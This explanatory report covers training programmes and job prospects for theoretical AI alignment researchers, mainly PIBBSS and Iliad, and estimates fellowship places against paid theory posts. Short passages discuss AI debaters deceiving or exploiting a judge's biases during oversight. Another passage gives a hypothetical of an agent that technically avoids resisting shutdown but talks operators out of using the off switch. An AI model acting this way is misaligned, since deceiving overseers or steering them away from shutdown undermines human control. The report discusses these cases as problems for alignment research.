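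Theorists reply that practitioners' current interests are a poor guide to what they will need for systems that don't exist yet. According to the Intensive's module on agent foundations, people must reason about superintelligent agents before they can learn from mistakes. Some theorists also think the present approach is failing. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus founded a nonprofit called Sequent because "alignment is not on track". They want techniques that would justify more confidence in the safety of superintelligent systems.

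This is a good reason to start early, but it doesn't show that any particular theorem will apply to the systems that are eventually built. Theory can also fail on systems that already exist. The Intensive has a day on worst-case proofs about neural networks, and Iliad teaches that such proofs give vacuous guarantees even for simple models. The course presents this as a reason to look for something between worst-case proof and average-case testing, though Shah could fairly call it an example of the problem.

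Debate, which the Intensive also teaches, comes closer to what Shah asked for. It is a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully check. Suppose one system reports the total of a million numbers, and a second system disputes it. The first system must give a subtotal for each half. If the total is wrong, either the subtotals don't add up to it or at least one of them is wrong, and the second system points to the error. After about 20 rounds of halving, a single number remains, which a human judge can check. Theorists have proved that under ideal conditions debate can settle any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it directly would take impractically long.

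Real debaters have limited abilities, and a dishonest one may make an argument so tangled that its opponent can't find the flaw. Researchers have started to test how much such departures from the ideal matter. At the same London workshop, Rory Greig of Google DeepMind showed that debate can make it harder for a model to manipulate an AI judge during training. Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute found that debate can backfire when debaters exploit a judge's systematic biases. The proof assumes that the judge gets the small checks right, so anyone using debate in practice will have to find out how often real judges do.

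## Whether the training leads to paid work in theory

The PIBBSS and Iliad fellowships last about three months, which is rarely long enough to finish a piece of theory. Fellows who want to carry on need someone to pay them, and sceptics doubt that there are enough employers.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what organisations have published about hiring, forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in the field in 2026. Senior researchers who could supervise them are scarce. John Teichman of MATS found the same shortage when interviewing 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well, so organisations look for people who need very little supervision. They rely heavily on references from colleagues who have worked with the candidate, which are more informative than interviews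 or even publications.

Employers also mostly want experimenters. MATS interviewed 31 people for *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024) and found strong demand for "Iterators", who quickly run experiments on an established research plan. Few organisations wanted "Connectors", the people Ryan Kidd hoped PIBBSS would train. Most small organisations had formed around one Connector's idea and didn't need another Connector.

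According to Teichman, employers still preferred Iterators in late 2025, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over day-to-day experiments. One reader worried that the jobs for Connectors might never appear. Even if they do, a pure theorist might not qualify, because Connectors usually know how to run experiments.

Early-career openings are rare in every kind of safety work. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight organisations on 17 June. About four (6%) were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles.

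Employers can't spare the supervision that beginners need. PIBBSS and Iliad partly avoid this problem because their fellowships are mainly for people at doctoral level or above. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that new programmes are still worth running if they draw on more senior people. But an experienced ecologist may be a beginner in alignment and need that same supervision.

### How many places and how many posts

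PIBBSS and Iliad scheduled about 200 to 340 training places on programmes starting in 2026. This is an estimate, because Iliad hasn't published the size of most of its cohorts.

| Programme | Cohorts | People per cohort | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS Fellowship | 2 | about 20 | 40 |
| Iliad Fellowship | 5 | unpublished, assumed to be 10 to 20 | 50 to 100 |
| Iliad Intensive | 6 | 16 in April, about 37 in August, assumed to be 16 to 37 in the others | 117 to 201 |

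The total excludes the January residency, whose size is also unpublished. It counts some people twice, because excellent work on Iliad's Intensive can lead to a place in its fellowship. The two fellowships alone have 90 to 140 places, which is the better figure to compare with the number of jobs because the Intensive is a short taught course.

Theory jobs are harder to count. In April 2026 Timaeus was hiring three research scientists, and described three kinds of candidate: an experimentalist, a theorist, and a statistician to improve its sampling methods. It wanted the theorist to have a graduate degree, preferably a doctorate, but didn't require deep knowledge of singular learning theory. Simplex has advertised jobs at two levels of seniority. In the senior listing, Astera Institute's *Senior Research Scientist*, it says it wants people who can do rigorous mathematics and also "get their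 hands dirty with real models and data".

PrincInt and the Fields Institute, a mathematics centre in Toronto, advertised two-year postdoctoral positions with a deadline in January 2026. The positions pay CAD 70,000 to 90,000 a year for research on the mathematics of interpretability, including the geometry of learning and methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data. The announcement doesn't give the number of positions, so the estimate below includes two.

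The Alignment Research Center (ARC) takes visiting researchers year-round, usually for ten weeks. Most of its team started that way, and ARC sets a much higher bar for people who apply directly for permanent posts. The EA Opportunities Board has listed ARC salaries of $150,000 to $400,000. ARC's page on the 80,000 Hours job board shows no open roles, so a count based on one board could easily miss ARC.

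Universities may be the largest source of paid theory work. The Alignment Project, a fund led by UK AISI, received more than 800 applications in its first round and chose 60 projects, in fields including mathematics, learning theory and economics. Four Canadian projects, which draw on fields such as game theory, statistics and physics, each received $165,000 for one year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Each grant could pay for a postdoc, though the project leaders may spend it on other things.

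MATS also runs a residency for people pursuing their own long-term research in any part of AI safety. According to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), it lasts 6 to 24 months, pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year, and takes up to 30 people a year.

| Source of posts | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | 1 | 1 |
| Simplex | 2 | 2 |
| Fields Institute | 2 | 2 |
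| ARC | 0 | 5 |
| MATS residency | 0 | 5 |
| University projects with Alignment Project grants | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 5 | 30 |

The high estimate is based on guesses that ARC and MATS each take five theorists a year and that a quarter of the 60 grants pay for one theorist each. On these figures, there were between 3 and 28 fellowship places for every theory post. Competition may be weaker than this ratio suggests, since some fellows already have jobs and many PIBBSS fellows don't work on theory. But people from every other programme can apply for the same posts, which may make it stronger. The count leaves out ordinary academic jobs, personal grants and unadvertised posts.

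Nearly all the posts in the low estimate involve the theory of neural networks. Job prospects in agent foundations are much worse. AIXI Labs, a three-person group that studies a mathematical model of an unlimited superintelligence, advertised in 2026 for someone to run experiments. CORAL, Vanessa Kosoy's research group, failed to raise the money for a third theorist through a public appeal. UK AISI funds theory elsewhere, but its own job advertisement, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* (2026), was for experimental work on model transparency. The sceptics' argument is therefore much stronger for a student of decision theory than for a student of singular learning theory.

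### The months after a fellowship

Theorists also find it hard to build a track record in three months. Dovetail, a small agent foundations group, ran a fellowship on a $60,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. It had 14 applicants and four fellows, one of whom came from an earlier project. According to *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, the fellows earned $25 an hour and had received about $24,000 between them by mid-February. That covers about 960 hours of work, or an average of six full-time weeks each.

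The fellows wrote four explanations of existing research, two posts with small original results, and two posts of ideas they had not yet formalised, but no papers. Dovetail's founder found that people needed about three months to learn the field, and extended the fellowship by four months to give them a better chance of results. The founder thought that similar programmes, including PIBBSS, produced papers mainly from projects built around an experiment. In three months, a fellow can train a small model, test a hypothesis and write up the answer, even if the hypothesis is wrong.

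Four fellows are too few to prove much, and the founder, who had led few projects, accepted some of the blame. But employers told Teichman that three months is often too short to tell who can work independently, and a theorist who leaves without a result gives them even less to judge.

PrincInt's Affiliate Program could fill this gap. It pays full-time affiliates $6,000 to $10,000 a month for 6 to 12 months and provides research and engineering support. When PIBBSS launched the programme, it hoped affiliates would publish research, join existing groups or found new ones. PrincInt has since said it is not actively enrolling new affiliates.

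Kosoy, a mentor for the summer 2026 PIBBSS fellowship, told applicants that exceptional fellows might be offered a further paid fellowship at CORAL, depending on funding. Kosoy also said that the learning-theoretic agenda had many problems ready to work on and needed more researchers. Finding money to pay them is harder. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy's appeal on the funding site Manifund, sought money for CORAL to pay a third researcher for about a year, but it raised nothing. CORAL had other backers, including ARIA and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and had spent about $400,000 in the previous year.

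The January residency was meant to help theorists create their own posts, and PIBBSS and Iliad hoped that some would start new research groups. This could add posts that no employer would have advertised, but grantmakers would have to assess the proposals. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that the field has a few dozen grantmakers worldwide, too few for its needs. In 2024, funders of independent researchers told MATS that they preferred proposals on a few promising directions to many speculative new ones. A theorist with an unusual idea could therefore find it hard to get even a short grant.

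How long the money will last depends on the employer. Simplex looks fairly secure, since its host, Astera Institute, has an endowment of more than $3 billion. Timaeus, which has about 20 people, relies on Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), UK AISI and others. In January 2026 it offered new researchers hourly contracts, and in April it let them choose between employment and contract work. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, or about a fifth.

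### Whether a theory post is the right measure

PIBBSS doesn't promise its fellows jobs in theoretical research. PIBBSS (2026) lists Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute, Oxford and Google among the places where former fellows have worked, and says others have started safety organisations. By this standard, a theorist who moves to useful experiments, or who returns to a university and supervises students in alignment, is a success. MATS reports that 80% of its participants from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety and 10% founded organisations in the field.

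*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* warns that MATS is prestigious and may place people more easily than other programmes. Chris Clay counted alumni from several fellowships and also got around 80%, but gave several reasons to doubt the number. Neither figure measures how many people found work in theory.

Mathematical skills partly carry over to experimental work. Timaeus wants its experimentalist to understand enough theory to follow the research, and AIXI Labs wants an experimenter who can learn its mathematics quickly. But both also want someone who can already build and run experiments on language models. A fellow who spends three months proving theorems won't learn to do that, and will usually need more training to move into experimental work.

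Some fellows would have entered the field without a fellowship, which makes the organisers' case harder to judge. PIBBSS thought that most of its 2022 fellows would otherwise have done something significantly different. If so, the programme changed their careers but also increased the number of people competing for work in alignment. Fellows who would have entered anyway don't add to that competition, but the programme deserves little credit for where they end up. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that people without a strong prior commitment to AI safety may be more likely to leave after a fellowship, but that it can make more difference to those who stay. Many of the scientists PIBBSS recruits from other fields probably lack that prior commitment.

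### When AI can prove the theorems

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until near the end, when Claude was far ahead of him. Most theorems in alignment are probably much easier than the Riemann hypothesis, so AI may be able to prove many of them once someone has stated them precisely.

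Research groups had begun to adjust before then. Timaeus said in April that AI assistants already did theoretical calculations, ran experiments and wrote code, and that the main bottleneck had become checking and supervising their work. It favoured candidates who had supervised graduate students, and counted experience with Lean as a plus. ARC has invited engineers to express interest in automating its research, though it has no firm plan to hire them. The organisations Teichman interviewed expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years, and to value research taste, the ability to choose promising problems, more highly.

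A theorem can be about the wrong thing even if its proof is correct. Suppose an AI system proves that any agent meeting some condition will never resist shutdown. If the definition of resistance covers only disabling the off switch, an agent could meet the condition and still talk its operators out of using the switch. A theorist has to notice this, fix the definition, and work out whether a real model could meet the condition.

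Such judgement becomes more valuable when proofs are easy to produce, but that doesn't mean more people will be paid for it. One experienced theorist working with AI might do what used to take a small group. Beginners will also find it harder to show what they can do, since AI can now write many of the routine proofs and explanations they used to learn from. Dovetail's founder, for example, encouraged fellows to write explanations partly because it helped them understand the research. AI will probably help established theorists and make the first job harder to get. It could also help beginners learn the field faster than Dovetail's fellows did, but there is little evidence on this yet.

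### Three kinds of applicant

A doctoral student who can take three months away from a thesis risks fairly little. Finishing the doctorate is still the priority, because Timaeus and Simplex both favour people who have one. It helps to choose a mentor whose group hires, since a detailed reference from that person may count for more than a paper. People working in agent foundations will probably depend on an academic career unless they also learn to run experiments.

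The shortage of theory jobs matters much less for a postdoc who has a job to return to. They can start a line of research during the fellowship and continue it at a university. The Alignment Project could fund this work, and UK AISI says the project's grants in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. Timaeus is also starting a fellows programme that lets tenured faculty and other senior researchers keep their existing positions, though a postdoc wouldn't be senior enough to join until later in their career.

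Someone with no academic position takes the biggest risk and should plan for several months without pay. The Intensive is much shorter than a fellowship, so it is a less risky way to find out whether theory suits them. Before accepting a longer fellowship, they should ask how many people in the last cohort had paid research work six months later, and how much of that work was in theory. They should also apply for posts before the fellowship ends. For example, Iliad's December fellowship finishes on 5 March 2027, and MATS next opens applications for its residency that month, so even a successful applicant would probably have a gap between the two.
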